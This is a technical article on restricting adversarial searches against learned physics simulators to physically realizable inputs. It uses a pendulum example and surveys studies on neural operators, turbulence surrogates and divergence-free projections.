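# Restricting adversarial searches on learned simulators to physically realizable inputs

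## What counts as a physically realizable input, and why attacks leave that set

A learned simulator, also called a surrogate, is a neural network that predicts what a physical system will do. It takes the system's current state and returns the state a moment later or, for problems that don't involve time, the solution, such as the pressure over a wing or the seepage of water through rock. Researchers train it on examples from a reference solver, which is either a trusted numerical program that solves the governing equations or the real system with instruments attached. They accept some loss of accuracy for speed, since the network produces its output in a single pass, while a numerical program may need thousands of small time steps.

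Speed makes it tempting to do safety work inside the network. An engineer who wants to show that a controller never drives a machine into a dangerous state can run the controller through millions of simulated situations, or prove a theorem about the controller and the simulator together. Neither is practical on the machine itself. But the theorem is about the network, and it holds of the machine only where the two agree. Write $F$ for the learned simulator and $G$ for the reference solver. Suppose they differ by at most $\eta$ at every state the simulated run passes through, and suppose the true dynamics stretch small differences by a factor of at most $L$ per step. In a rollout, a long prediction that feeds the network its own output again and again, the gap between prediction and reality after $n$ steps is then at most

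$$\eta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}),$$

because each step multiplies the old error by $L$ and adds a new one of size $\eta$. A single state along the way where the network is badly wrong makes $\eta$ large and the guarantee useless.

A low average error on held-out examples does not bound $\eta$, which is a worst case. People therefore look for the worst case with an adversarial search, which optimizes over inputs to make the network's error as large as possible. Any failure it finds is a counterexample to the claim that $F$ and $G$ agree. Finding no failure does not prove that they agree, although it is some evidence if the search was strong. But a search with no limits on its inputs often returns states that no real system could occupy, and those have no bearing on the machine.

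A pendulum illustrates most of what can go wrong. A 1 kg bob is fixed to the end of a rigid, weightless rod 1 m long, and a motor at the frictionless pivot exerts a torque of at most 1 N·m. The learned simulator stores the state as four numbers: the bob's horizontal position $x$, its height $y$ relative to the pivot, and its velocities $v_x$ and $v_y$. The training data come from swings of less than 30 degrees to either side. Near the upright position, $L$ is about 1.37 for a 0.1 s step, so the sum in the bound is about 60 over one second, and an error of 1 mm per step can grow to 6 cm.

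### The search and its three objectives

With bold $\mathbf{x}$ for the whole input, the search is

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}\in R}\ \lVert F(\mathbf{x}) - G(\mathbf{x})\rVert ,$$

where $R$ is the set of inputs that the search may return. A restriction is any rule that defines $R$. The usual rule comes from work on image classifiers: start from a known example and allow any perturbation $\delta$ whose size stays below a budget $\varepsilon$. The search computes how the error changes with each input number, takes a step uphill, and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever it strays out. The cheapest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step and moves every number by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

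What the search climbs matters as much as where it may go. Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, distinguishes three objectives:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \lVert F(\mathbf{x}+\delta) - F(\mathbf{x})\rVert,\quad
\mathcal{L}_2 = \lVert F(\mathbf{x}+\delta) - G(\mathbf{x})\rVert,\quad
\mathcal{L}_3 = \lVert F(\mathbf{x}+\delta) - G(\mathbf{x}+\delta)\rVert .$$

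$\mathcal{L}_1$ measures how far the network's output at the perturbed input is from its original output, $\mathcal{L}_2$ how far it is from the original correct answer, and $\mathcal{L}_3$ how far it is from the solver's answer at the perturbed input. $\mathcal{L}_2$ is sensible for a photograph of a cat, since a cat with a little noise on it is still a cat. In physics, the correct answer changes with the input. A pendulum balanced exactly upright stays there, but one that starts with a lean of one degree leans by about eleven degrees a second later. A perfect simulator reproduces this, yet $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ both count it as about eleven degrees of error. Only $\mathcal{L}_3$ is zero, as Sun points out for any network that matches its solver. Conversely, a simulator that predicts "still upright" for every starting lean scores zero on $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$,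 although its prediction here is wrong by about eleven degrees.

To climb $\mathcal{L}_3$, the search needs to know how the solver's answer responds to the input as well as how the network's does. The gradient of half its square is

$$\bigl(DF - DG\bigr)^{\!*}\,\bigl(F - G\bigr),$$

with all terms at the perturbed input, where $DF$ and $DG$ are the derivatives of network and solver and the star marks the adjoint (for arrays, the transpose). Sun calls the attack that uses all of this solver-integrated. He tried it mainly on Fourier neural operators, networks that do part of their work on the frequencies of the input field, and on three standard problems: Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional caricature of a fluid; Darcy flow, the steady seepage of a fluid through porous material; and the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations for an incompressible fluid. On one Navier–Stokes input the attack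 raised the distance between network and solver from 34.82 to 263.9, about 7.6 times.

The averages show how much the choice of objective matters. Sun scored every attack by the final distance between the learned simulator's prediction and the solver's answer at the perturbed input. Units differ between problems, so the averages can only be compared within a row.

| Problem and budget | Attack on $\mathcal{L}_1$ | Attack on $\mathcal{L}_2$ | Attack on $\mathcal{L}_3$ |
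|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, $\varepsilon$ = 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers, $\varepsilon$ = 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy, 100 changed grid points | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Darcy, 875 changed grid points | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes, $\varepsilon$ = 8 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 126.8 |
| Navier–Stokes, $\varepsilon$ = 64 | 190.8 | 88.6 | 324.6 |

In the Burgers rows, an eightfold larger budget did not make the first two attacks any more effective. In a separate Burgers test on 50 held-out inputs, the network's mean squared error was 102 millionths before any attack. Attacks on $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ left it at 96 and 94, slightly below the original error, while the full attack raised it to 273. The weaker attacks had found inputs where the physics changes a lot and the network follows it well, so running only those attacks would have made the network look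 robust. Calling the solver at each step but ignoring its derivative did no better, at 92. For Darcy flow, Sun also tried a stand-in that needs no solver, the amount by which the network's answer violates the governing equation, and the final error stayed at about 0.0245 whatever the budget.

The full attack is slow and uses a lot of memory. One forward pass on a Navier–Stokes example took the network about 0.02 seconds and the solver 1.84. A full attack step on one example took about seven seconds and some 20 GiB of memory, because the computer must keep the solver's intermediate states to work backwards through them. Where a solver offers no derivative, estimating one by nudging each input number in turn would take 131,072 solver runs per step on a 256-by-256 grid. The full attack also does not always find the worst input. At the largest Navier–Stokes budget, a variant that dropped part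 of the solver's gradient reached a slightly higher average error, 330 against 325. The error that a search reports is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum over $R$.

Earlier work had tried to avoid this computation. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators* (Adesoji and Chen, 2022) also aimed to compare predictions with the solver's answer at the perturbed input. For Burgers and Darcy, though, the solver needed a complete, finely sampled field of a particular form, and the attack produced coarser fields. Adesoji and Chen instead generated 5,000 random fields for Burgers and 10,000 for Darcy, picked the one closest to each perturbed input, and used its solution as the correct answer. They concede that a perturbed input can be very different from its closest match. When it is, some of the measured error is just the difference between two unrelated states.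 Sun tested a similar lookup on Burgers with 20,000 stored fields, and at the largest budget it produced about a quarter of the error that the full attack did.

### Five kinds of allowed set

The budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far an input may move, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting input could physically occur. Sun chose a budget on total squared size (the $L_2$ norm) because it gives smoother perturbations, which he calls "more plausible PDE initial conditions". His strongest attacks on Burgers and Navier–Stokes still produced finer ripples than his weak ones. Whether inputs with such ripples count as physically realizable depends on which of several sets we mean.

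The widest choice for $R$ is all arrays of the right shape. For the pendulum that means any four numbers, nearly all of which describe nothing. A rigid rod ties them together with two equations,

$$x^2 + y^2 = 1, \qquad x\,v_x + y\,v_y = 0 .$$

A pendulum's state $(x, y, v_x, v_y)$ must satisfy two constraints. The rod has a fixed length, and the bob cannot move along the rod. The possible states therefore form a two-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space, and a random step leaves that surface just as a random step from a point on a globe leaves the globe. For example, when the bob is at the bottom of its swing and moving right at 1 m/s, its state is $(0, -1, 1, 0)$. A small change stays on the surface only if it leaves $y$ alone and changes $v_y$ by the same amount as $x$. The fast gradient sign method with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ must change $y$ by 0.05, so all sixteen of its possible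 steps shorten or lengthen the rod by about 5 percent.

Attacks leave the surface only partly by chance. Every training example has a rod exactly one metre long, so the data don't determine how the network should respond to a rod of 95 centimetres. That response depends on the network's starting weights and the training procedure, and it may well be large. An uphill search follows the steepest direction, and steep directions are easy to find where no training data has flattened the network's response. Researchers call the thin region where the training examples lie the data manifold, and much of what an unrestricted search finds is the network's arbitrary behaviour just off it. A turbulence surrogate has the same weakness on a much larger scale, with incompressibility as the constraint instead of the rod's fixed length.

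A narrower choice is the set of solver-compatible states, those the reference solver can start from. The comparison requires at least this, since $G(\mathbf{x})$ is otherwise undefined. But compatibility is a property of the program, and a solver may accept a physically impossible state. A pendulum solver that treats the rod as a very stiff spring will run from a wrong length of 95 centimetres and return rapid, violent oscillations. Another, which first converts the four numbers into an angle and a rate of turn, will discard the wrong length without warning and return an ordinary swing. A learned simulator could therefore have a large error against one solver and a small error against the other on the same input.

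A state is realizable if the real system could occupy it under some possible history. A bob that circles at 1,000 m/s satisfies both equations, and either solver accepts it, but the rod would have to withstand a pull of a million newtons, so the state is solver-compatible but not realizable. Conversely, a pendulum with a cracked, flexing rod is realizable, but a solver that assumes a rigid rod cannot represent it, so a search that relies on that solver will not find failures there.

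Reachable states are the realizable ones that the system can get to from an allowed start, by allowed actions, in a given time. The motor's torque of 1 N·m balances gravity at about 6 degrees from the vertical, so it cannot simply lift the bob to the top. It can pump. If it always pushes in the direction of motion, each half-swing adds energy equal to the torque times the angle covered, and for a swing from $\theta_n$ on one side to $\theta_{n+1}$ on the other (in radians) the energy balance is

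$$9.81\,(\cos\theta_n - \cos\theta_{n+1}) = \theta_n + \theta_{n+1}.$$

Starting from 30 degrees, the edge of the training data, the bob rises to about 43 degrees on the far side, then 56, 70, 87, 107 and 136, and goes over the top on the seventh half-swing. Starting from rest at the bottom, it takes nine half-swings. In only about three seconds from rest, the motor can raise the bob no further than 36 degrees, so whether the upright position is reachable depends on the time allowed.

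Training-like states are those that score highly under a prior, meaning a probability distribution or energy function fitted to data or derived from theory. The height $y$ never rises above −0.87 in the pendulum's data, so a prior fitted to them rates the upright position, $y = +1$, among the least likely states. Yet even the weakest motor can bring the pendulum upright in seven half-swings. The score therefore depends as much on how the data were collected as on what the system can do.

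A storm heavier than any in a region's record, for example, is unlike that region's data but physically possible. A network will not necessarily fail on such a storm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe AI weather models that can forecast extreme rain with no precedent in one region when similar events are common elsewhere.

Designers sometimes restrict a search implicitly through how they store the state. If a pendulum is stored as an angle and a rate of turn, no attack on those two numbers can give it the wrong rod length. In Sun's Navier–Stokes test, the input is vorticity, the local spin of the fluid, and the velocity the solver derives from it is incompressible by construction. The network reads ten successive frames, but the attack alters only the first and the solver computes the other nine, so all ten belong to a single possible evolution. Sun's Darcy attack switches the material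 at chosen grid points between the two permeabilities in the training data, 3 and 12. This keeps the values valid but does not constrain their pattern. The training materials came in smooth patches, and an attack that picks points one at a time can scatter specks through them.

### False alarms and missed failures

Let $U$ be the set of states that can occur in use. A false alarm is a failure that the search finds in $R$ but outside $U$. A missed failure is a real failure in $U$ that lies outside $R$, so the search can never return it. Widening $R$ tends to produce more false alarms and narrowing it more missed failures, and only a restriction that matches $U$ avoids both. If $R$ includes all arrays, the pendulum search returns rods of the wrong length. If $R$ includes only states like those in training, the search cannot find the simulator's errors at the upright position, which is the most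 delicate position because the pendulum is nearly balanced there.

An engineer who examines a false alarm can often see what is wrong with it, though this takes some time. A missed failure leaves no trace, because the search ends with a small number that looks like a good result.

$U$ also depends on what controls the pendulum. In a clock, the bob never comes near the top, so a simulator failure there is a false alarm. If the same bob is connected to the motor and the torque is chosen by a planner, an algorithm that picks actions by predicting their results with the learned simulator, the top becomes an ordinary position. The planner may even steer the bob there because of a simulator error, if the error makes the upright position look better than it is. A restriction fitted to logs of past use therefore goes out of date when a more capable controller takes over.

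### Five scientific fields under attack

In *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) applied the fast gradient sign method to five scientific networks of several kinds and compared it with random noise of the same size. The targeted perturbation generally did more damage in all five.

They determine the correct answer differently from field to field. For methane, they trained a network on 160 arrangements of the molecule, shifted the atoms by about 1 percent, and recomputed the true energies and forces at the shifted positions with VASP, a standard quantum-chemistry program. Against these values, the network's errors were still severe, and worst under the targeted shifts. This is the cleanest of the five results because the score is $\mathcal{L}_3$, even though the attack took a single step and had no derivative of the solver. For weather, they changed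 the input of the forecasting network FourCastNet by roughly 5 percent and repeated the change at every step of the rollout. This produced spurious wind patterns that random noise did not cause. They compared the forecasts with the recorded weather, which followed from the unperturbed state, so the score is closer to $\mathcal{L}_2$, and some unknown part of the gap is how far the real atmosphere would have moved under the same change.

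For air flow around a wing section, Zhang and colleagues attacked NNfoil-C, a network that takes sixteen numbers: two spatial coordinates, the flow speed and angle, and twelve numbers for the section's shape. They perturbed only the coordinates, by 3 percent, reasoning that small changes in flow or shape may alter the true flow considerably. With random noise, the error in surface pressure generally stayed below 10 percent, while the attack almost always pushed it above 10 percent and in some cases to 20 percent. Holding the other fourteen numbers fixed avoids recomputing the flow, but the restriction looks badly chosen for two reasons. The search cannot find failures at slightly different angles or speeds, which aircraft meet all the time. And a point moved 3 percent off the surface lies inside the metal or out in the stream, where surface pressure is no longer obviously the right comparison.

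The networks in the remaining two fields have small inputs. One takes a single number, the temperature of the hot matter of quarks and gluons that existed shortly after the Big Bang, and returns its pressure. Every temperature in the tested range is physically realizable, so the kind of false alarm seen with the pendulum cannot occur. The team kept the shifts small to stay where reliable reference calculations exist. At most temperatures the attack caused more error than random noise, but at 0.24 GeV noise caused more, since a single gradient step can miss a larger error slightly further away. The other network chooses which antenna beam a 5G phone should use, so it is more a decision rule than a simulator. A disturbance of about 5 percent cut its data rate from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second, level with the conventional method it was meant to outperform.

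Zhang and colleagues argue that such perturbations matter even without an attacker, because natural measurement errors might happen to line up with the harmful direction. They note that with one input number, random noise has an even chance of doing so. FourCastNet takes about 20.7 million input numbers (20 variables on a grid of 720 by 1,440), so random noise will not line up by chance. Measurement errors would need a structure that resembles the attack, and the preprint does not show that they have one.

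The journal version, *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), appeared in July 2026. According to its abstract, adversarial weaknesses "have not been thoroughly explored" in sciences where physical constraints and numerical stability are critical, and the patterns of failure differ between the five fields. That fits how the team had to set its limits, using a different consideration each time: what the chemistry program could recompute, which inputs could change without changing the flow, and how far the reference data reached.

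## Turbulent flow: projecting attacks onto states the solver accepts

Water, and air at low speed, hardly compress, so whatever flows into a small region must also flow out of it. In symbols, the velocity field $\mathbf{u}$ has zero divergence:

$$\nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = \frac{\partial u_x}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial u_y}{\partial y} + \frac{\partial u_z}{\partial z} = 0 .$$

A learned simulator of a flow stores three velocity numbers at every grid point, and an unrestricted attack on them can easily break this equation, just as an unrestricted attack on the pendulum can change the length of its rod. In *Staying on the Attractor*, Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulator of three-dimensional turbulence and, after every step of the search, removed any divergence the step had introduced. To turn the attacks into training examples, they used the reference solver to compute what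 the flow would really do from each state they found. Their experiments also test the assumption, implied by the term "false alarm", that a failure at a state no real flow visits cannot matter.

### The states a turbulent flow visits

The flow is a standard test case in which a random force stirs fluid in a cube at the largest scales. The cube has periodic faces, so fluid that leaves on the right re-enters on the left. The stirring makes large eddies, which break up into smaller ones, and at the smallest scales viscosity turns the motion into heat. The reference solver is a direct numerical simulation (DNS), which resolves eddies of every size, here on a grid of 128 points a side. The learned simulator is a U-Net, a network that processes the field at several resolutions and combines the results. Its input is the three velocity components and the pressure at every grid point, about 8.4 million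 numbers, and its output is the state one twentieth of a turnover time later. A turnover time is roughly how long a large eddy takes to rotate once.

When stirring and viscosity balance on average, the flow stays within a set of velocity fields called the attractor, which is narrower than the set of realizable states. Dai and colleagues let every simulated flow settle for about twelve turnover times before recording it, so the training data contain no start-up flows, even though real flows go through a start-up phase.

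A rollout leaves the attractor because of its own errors. One step of the baseline network is wrong by about 5 percent of the state's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). The next step starts from that slightly wrong state, which is unlike anything in the training data, and within about a turnover time the rollout fails. It may blow up, with its energy growing instead of settling, or freeze, with each output nearly repeating the one before. It may also keep moving at a plausible energy while its fine structure goes wrong.

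Turbulent chaos amplifies errors too slowly to explain this. The difference between two DNS runs that start 0.1 percent apart grows by a factor of $e$ every 1.15 turnover times, so a 5 percent error should grow to about 14 percent in that time. By then, the energy of a rollout that blows up has grown more than sevenfold.

Dai and colleagues therefore perturbed states by 0.1 percent of their norm in chosen directions and measured the factor by which one step of the solver and one step of the network each enlarged or shrank the perturbation.

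| Direction of the nudge | Solver | Baseline network |
|---|---|---|
| Random, mostly in the finest eddies | 0.417 | 1.04 |
| Shaped like the network's own error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Largest growth found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |

The real dynamics damp a fine-grained disturbance by more than half in a single step, while the network carries all of it forward. The network's worst direction is also nearly orthogonal to the solver's, with a cosine that never exceeded 0.004 in absolute value. If the network's worst direction stayed fixed, an error component along it that began at one ten-thousandth the size of the state would grow as large as the state in nine steps, at a factor of 2.86 per step. At the solver's factor of 1.036, the same growth would take about 260 steps. The worst direction changes as the flow moves, so real errors may grow more slowly, but the run on which the team measured 2.86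 did blow up at step 13.

### The attack and its projection

Each attack starts from a training state $\mathbf{x}$ and adds a perturbation $\delta$ whose norm is 5 percent of the state's, the size of the baseline's one-step error. Thirty gradient steps then push $\delta$ toward one of three goals, which match the ways a rollout goes wrong. A freeze-inducing attack minimizes $\lVert F(\mathbf{x}+\delta) - (\mathbf{x}+\delta)\rVert$, so that the network returns its input nearly unchanged. An amplification-inducing attack maximizes

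$$\frac{\lVert g(\mathbf{x}+\delta) - g(\mathbf{x})\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert},\qquad g(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{x},$$

which is the growth factor of the change that the network makes. A physics-violating attack looks for inputs whose predicted next state has a large divergence and a sudden jump in energy. None of the three contains the solver $G$, unlike Sun's attack on $\mathcal{L}_3$.

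The projection is easiest to derive in Fourier space, where the velocity field is a sum of waves:

$$\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{r}) = \sum_{\mathbf{k}} \hat{\mathbf{u}}(\mathbf{k})\, e^{i\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{r}} .$$

The wavevector $\mathbf{k}$ points along the direction in which a wave varies, and its length measures how fine the wave is. The three complex numbers in $\hat{\mathbf{u}}(\mathbf{k})$ give the velocity that the wave contributes. Taking the divergence multiplies each wave by $i\mathbf{k}\,\cdot$, and different waves cannot cancel each other, so the whole field has zero divergence only if

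$$\mathbf{k}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}}(\mathbf{k}) = 0 \quad\text{for every } \mathbf{k}.$$

A wave that varies along the $x$ axis may therefore move fluid along $y$ or $z$, as when layers slide past one another, but not along $x$, which would bunch the fluid up. The projection removes the forbidden part of each wave:

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}(\mathbf{k}) \;\to\; \hat{\mathbf{u}}(\mathbf{k}) - \frac{\mathbf{k}\,\bigl(\mathbf{k}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}}(\mathbf{k})\bigr)}{|\mathbf{k}|^2} .$$

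The result's dot product with $\mathbf{k}$ is zero, as required. The removed part is perpendicular to what remains, so their energies sum to the original energy, and no divergence-free field is closer to the original. A uniform current, the wave with $\mathbf{k}=0$, has no divergence and is unchanged.

Now suppose the perturbation is isotropic random noise, whose three velocity components are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every wavevector. Each wave then carries an average energy of $3\sigma^2$. With $\mathbf{n} = \mathbf{k}/|\mathbf{k}|$, the projection removes on average

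$$\mathbb{E}\,|\mathbf{n}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}}|^2 = \sum_{i,j} n_i n_j\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat u_i \hat u_j^{*}\bigr] = \sigma^2\sum_i n_i^2 = \sigma^2 ,$$

exactly one third, whatever the direction of the wave. With hundreds of thousands of waves in the box, any single draw of noise will come very close to this average. An attack's gradient is not random, and it can lose anything from none of its energy to nearly all of it.

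The solver also discards the finest third of the wavenumbers along each axis, which in the usual form of the rule leaves 85 of 128. This step, known as dealiasing, is needed because multiplying velocities on the grid turns very fine waves into still finer ones, which would appear on the grid as coarse waves. Noise added to every velocity value on the grid therefore keeps $(85/128)^3 \approx 29$ percent of its energy after dealiasing, and about 20 percent once the projection removes a third of what remains. The states the solver accepts have roughly 1.2 million independent velocity values, compared with the 6.3 million stored on the grid.

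After each projection, the search rescales $\delta$ to the 5 percent budget. The perturbed state stays divergence-free, because any multiple of a divergence-free field is divergence-free, and so is its sum with a divergence-free state. The pendulum's constraint surface, by contrast, is curved, so a 5 cm sideways step from the bottom stretches the rod by about a millimetre, even though the rod permits motion in that direction.

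After the search, the team runs the solver once per state, for four simulator steps, to get the training targets. Building and labelling all the extra training states took about as long as two of the model's 48 training epochs, and most of that time went into searching on the network. Sun, who keeps the solver inside the loop, had enough computing power for only six rounds of adversarial training on two-dimensional Navier–Stokes. Sun reports that these rounds lowered the final-frame error on 364 of the 402 test datasets he retained and raised it on 38.

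Dai and colleagues also tried an attack that uses gradient ascent on the true one-step error, with about thirty solver calls per state. After training on 66 of the states it found, the network lasted 45 steps, compared with 76 after training on 66 states from the three solver-free objectives. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the solver-free attacks, because the error attack treated the solver's output as a constant and ignored its derivative, the same shortcut that had failed for Sun on Burgers' equation.

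### What the projection lets through

Dai and colleagues call a state "solver-compatible" if the DNS can start from it, and call a predicted state admissible "if it could be a state of the flow". Reversing the velocity at every point of a state on the attractor shows the difference. The new field is still divergence-free, contains no waves that are too fine, and has the same energy at every scale, so the solver will run from it. But velocity differences in real turbulence have negative skewness (−0.51 in the team's data), which goes with energy passing from large eddies to small ones. Reversal changes the skewness to +0.51, and for a while energy would flow from the small eddies back to the large, which does not happen in a stirred fluid in practice.

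The 5 percent budget leaves a similar gap. A perturbation of that size has 0.25 percent of the state's energy, well below the roughly 12 percent by which the total energy of the DNS itself fluctuates. But turbulent energy falls by orders of magnitude toward the smallest eddies, so a perturbation concentrated at those scales may well have more energy than the eddies already there. The perturbed state can therefore pass every check on divergence and total energy and still have a fine structure that no real flow shows.

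Dai and colleagues tested whether violations of incompressibility ruin the baseline's rollouts by projecting every output onto the divergence-free fields before feeding it back. The failure moved only from step 13 to step 14. This is a single run, but the difference is so small that repeats would hardly change the result. Because the projected rollout failed without ever containing a state with divergence, a search confined to divergence-free fields still includes the kind of failure that ends these rollouts, and it avoids a large class of false alarms.

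*Project and Generate* (2026) instead builds the same operation, known as the Leray projection, into its models of two-dimensional turbulence. The experiments are meant to show that a hard constraint improves accuracy and stability. This does not contradict the 13-to-14 result, because Dai and colleagues corrected the outputs of a network trained without the constraint, and a network trained with it may end up with different weights. The generative version also uses a curl to produce divergence-free starting noise. The curl of any smooth field has zero divergence, so a search over the underlying field would need no projection.

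A search over solver-compatible states misses some inputs that the network receives in a rollout. The baseline fails the incompressibility check within its first four steps, so the network soon receives inputs with divergence, which the search can never return. Dai and colleagues cover these inputs by collecting states from the network's own rollouts. They keep the raw output as the training input but start the solver from its projection, so the network learns to map an impossible state to the future of the nearest possible one. The correct answer for an impossible state is therefore a convention, though a sensible one, just as it is for the pendulum solver that discards a wrong rod length.

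### What the extra training states achieved

The method, off-attractor supervision, pairs every disturbed state with its own future. Common alternatives pair it with the future of the undisturbed state it came from, which is the same substitution as using $\mathcal{L}_2$ in place of $\mathcal{L}_3$. For fine noise, this introduces little error, since the flow erases most of the noise. But a rollout's error barely shrinks in one step (the factor of 0.94 above), so the label is wrong by nearly the full error the network is supposed to learn to handle.

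The table compares the methods with the same network and training budget. A rollout fails if its energy leaves the range from about one seventh to seven times the starting value, or if it freezes, changing by less than 3 percent per step for three steps in a row. Real flow changes by 10 to 25 percent per step. An error of 1 is no better than predicting no motion. Enstrophy, a measure of the total spin in the small eddies, should be 1.

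| Training method | Steps to failure | Error at step 15 | Enstrophy relative to DNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one step at a time | 21 | 3.50 | 932 |
| Noise on the inputs | 29 | 1.28 | 576 |
| Pushforward (inputs from the network's own previous step) | 24 | 1.14 | 1,771 |
| Unrolled (errors traced through four steps) | 89 | 0.83 | 32.6 |
| Denoising of each prediction | 88 | 1.03 | 17.7 |
| Off-attractor supervision | 721 | 0.74 | 7.4 |

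Over five training runs, the new method's median failure time ranged from 705 to 784 steps, while no compared method passes 110 steps even if freezing is ignored. Adding 984 frames of ordinary DNS instead, about as many as the 968 labelled frames in the team's own set, brought the network to only 47 steps. The new method reduced the worst growth factor from 2.86 to 1.01, close to the solver's, but random fine disturbances still persist where the real flow would damp them.

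The set holds 242 states: 132 from the model's own rollouts, 66 from attacks, and 44 made by disturbing training states along directions measured with the solver. Leaving out the rollout states cuts the failure time from 721 steps to 54, and leaving out the attacks cuts it to 396. The evidence for the rollout states is much stronger. When Dai and colleagues built the whole set in one pass instead of in stages, the version without rollout states again failed at step 54, but the version without attacks lasted 636 steps, longer than any of the five runs with the full set, which froze between steps 173 and 617. They conclude that they cannot determine what the attacks contribute in this setting. The evidence that attacks help rests largely on the 396 figure, which comes from one run of the staged procedure.

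Training on rollout states alone produced a model whose predicted flow stopped moving at step 86, although its energy stayed in range for 674 steps. An audit based only on energy would have ranked the model close to the best.

### When failures off the attractor count

In a rollout, the set $U$ of states that can occur in use depends on the network as well as on the machine and its controller. If $X_0$ is the set of starting states, the network must handle

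$$U = X_0 \,\cup\, F(X_0) \,\cup\, F(F(X_0)) \,\cup\, \dots$$

and after the first step nothing obliges these states to resemble a real flow. A failure at a state that no fluid ever occupies can then be a real failure of the simulator in use.

The argument does not show that every failure off the attractor counts, but the experiments give some evidence that the attacked states matter. Training on the 66 attack states alone delayed the failure from step 13 to step 76. All the test rollouts started from genuine flow states, so if the attacked states were irrelevant to rollouts, learning the right answers there should not have helped. The training could also have made the network more stable overall, as its worst growth factor dropped to 2.10, and the improvement would then be weaker evidence about those particular states. Even so, the result makes it hard to dismiss them as false alarms.

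When the team added very late rollout states, from steps 64 and 96, to its set, however, freezing came back in every training run. A plausible explanation is that such late states mostly reflect earlier errors and that a repaired network would never reach them. Since $U$ depends on $F$, retraining changes $U$, and a failure that mattered for the original network may not matter for the retrained one. For this reason, the team collected new rollout states after the first stage of training. A set built in one pass using the original network gave less stable results.

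There is a strong case for counting such failures when the simulator runs without correction for more than about one turnover time, which is 20 steps here. Climate emulators run this way, and so do planners that look far ahead, which also introduce unusual states through the actions they try. The case is weak for a simulator that predicts a single step from freshly measured states. Its inputs come from the real flow plus instrument error, so a state such as the reversed flow never occurs, and a search that returns one has found a false alarm.

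Treating it as a real failure would make the simulator worse at predicting the next step. The network with off-attractor supervision had the highest one-step validation loss of the U-Nets compared, 1.7 times the baseline's. An engineer who needed only the next step would do better with the baseline, even though it blows up after 21 steps.

A simulator that runs longer without failing is also not necessarily accurate. The improved simulator's error reaches 1 at about step 20, so for most of the 721 steps its flow moves like turbulence but does not match the true flow from the same starting state. Some of this error is unavoidable in a chaotic system, but two DNS runs that start 5 percent apart stay recognizably similar for about six turnover times. The simulated small eddies also spin too much, making enstrophy too high by a factor of 7.4. The longer rollouts are of little help to someone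 who needs a bound on $\eta$ at each step.

The learned simulator does not receive the random stirring force as input, which limits how small an error a search can attribute to the network. When Dai and colleagues ran the reference solver (DNS) from one state under different random forces, the next states differed by 0.8 to 0.9 percent of the velocity norm. An error smaller than that may simply reflect the missing force.

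The experiments cover a narrow range of flows. The Reynolds number, which measures how strongly turbulence outweighs viscosity, is about 47 when based on small-eddy size. The grid limits it to this value because more turbulent flows have eddies too fine for 128 points a side to resolve. A second, less turbulent flow at about 35 gave a similar gain, from 77 steps to 540.

The choice of network matters more. A Fourier neural operator trained in the ordinary way froze at step 17, although its energy stayed in range for 408 steps. Off-attractor supervision delayed the freeze only to step 35. Dai and colleagues suggest that this kind of network, which processes a fixed set of coarse waves, tends toward a smoothed field that keeps its energy but stops moving. Sun's attacks were mainly on networks of this kind, so the remedy's weak effect on them is a sizeable limitation.

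### Other ways to limit the perturbation

In *Adversarial vulnerability of machine-learning surrogates for computational fluid dynamics* (Physical Review Research, 2026), Chen, Cao and Zhang attacked surrogates for two-dimensional flows. According to Dai and colleagues, the audit covered Fourier neural operators and U-Nets on three flows and found both fragile. Chen, Cao and Zhang also judged ordinary adversarial training impractical, because every new training example needs a new simulation. Dai and colleagues do not describe which perturbations the audit allowed, and its practical relevance depends on them. If the perturbed fields had divergence, an unknown share of the fragility consists of false alarms that the projection would remove.

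*StablePDENet* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit rule for simpler equations. Its search may return any "admissible" input, a term it defines differently from Dai and colleagues. A perturbed source or starting condition must lead to a well-posed numerical solution, and coefficients must stay within a prescribed positive range. This definition is close to solver-compatible. The search also limits the size of the perturbation in one of two ways. The pointwise budget lets every sampled value move by up to $\varepsilon$. With the band-limited budget, the perturbation is built from a fixed number of smooth waves, and their combined size is capped relative to the input.

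Under the pointwise budget, neighbouring values may move in opposite directions, and Huang and colleagues say that this form is a stress test rather than a model of measurement noise. Their heat-conduction problem shows why the distinction matters. The network reads the starting temperature at 101 points on a rod of length 1, and the diffusion coefficient is 0.01. A zigzag between neighbouring points has a wavelength of 0.02, and diffusion damps it at a rate of

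$$0.01 \times \left(\frac{2\pi}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 987$$

per unit of time, so it is practically gone after half a percent of the simulated period. An ideal simulator would hardly notice it. The unprotected network's error rose from 1.2 percent on clean inputs to 54 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 106 percent at 0.10, measured against recomputed solutions.

In their Poisson problem, which gives the shape of a loaded string, the corresponding errors were 6.6, 791 and 1,560 percent. The training loads were all cubic polynomials. A cubic has four coefficients and the network takes 100 input values, so the training data left the network's response undetermined in 96 of the 100 input directions. Whether failures in those directions are false alarms depends on where the loads come from. The string equation allows ragged loads, and an engineer can hang weights anywhere, whereas diffusion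 smooths out a ragged temperature profile.

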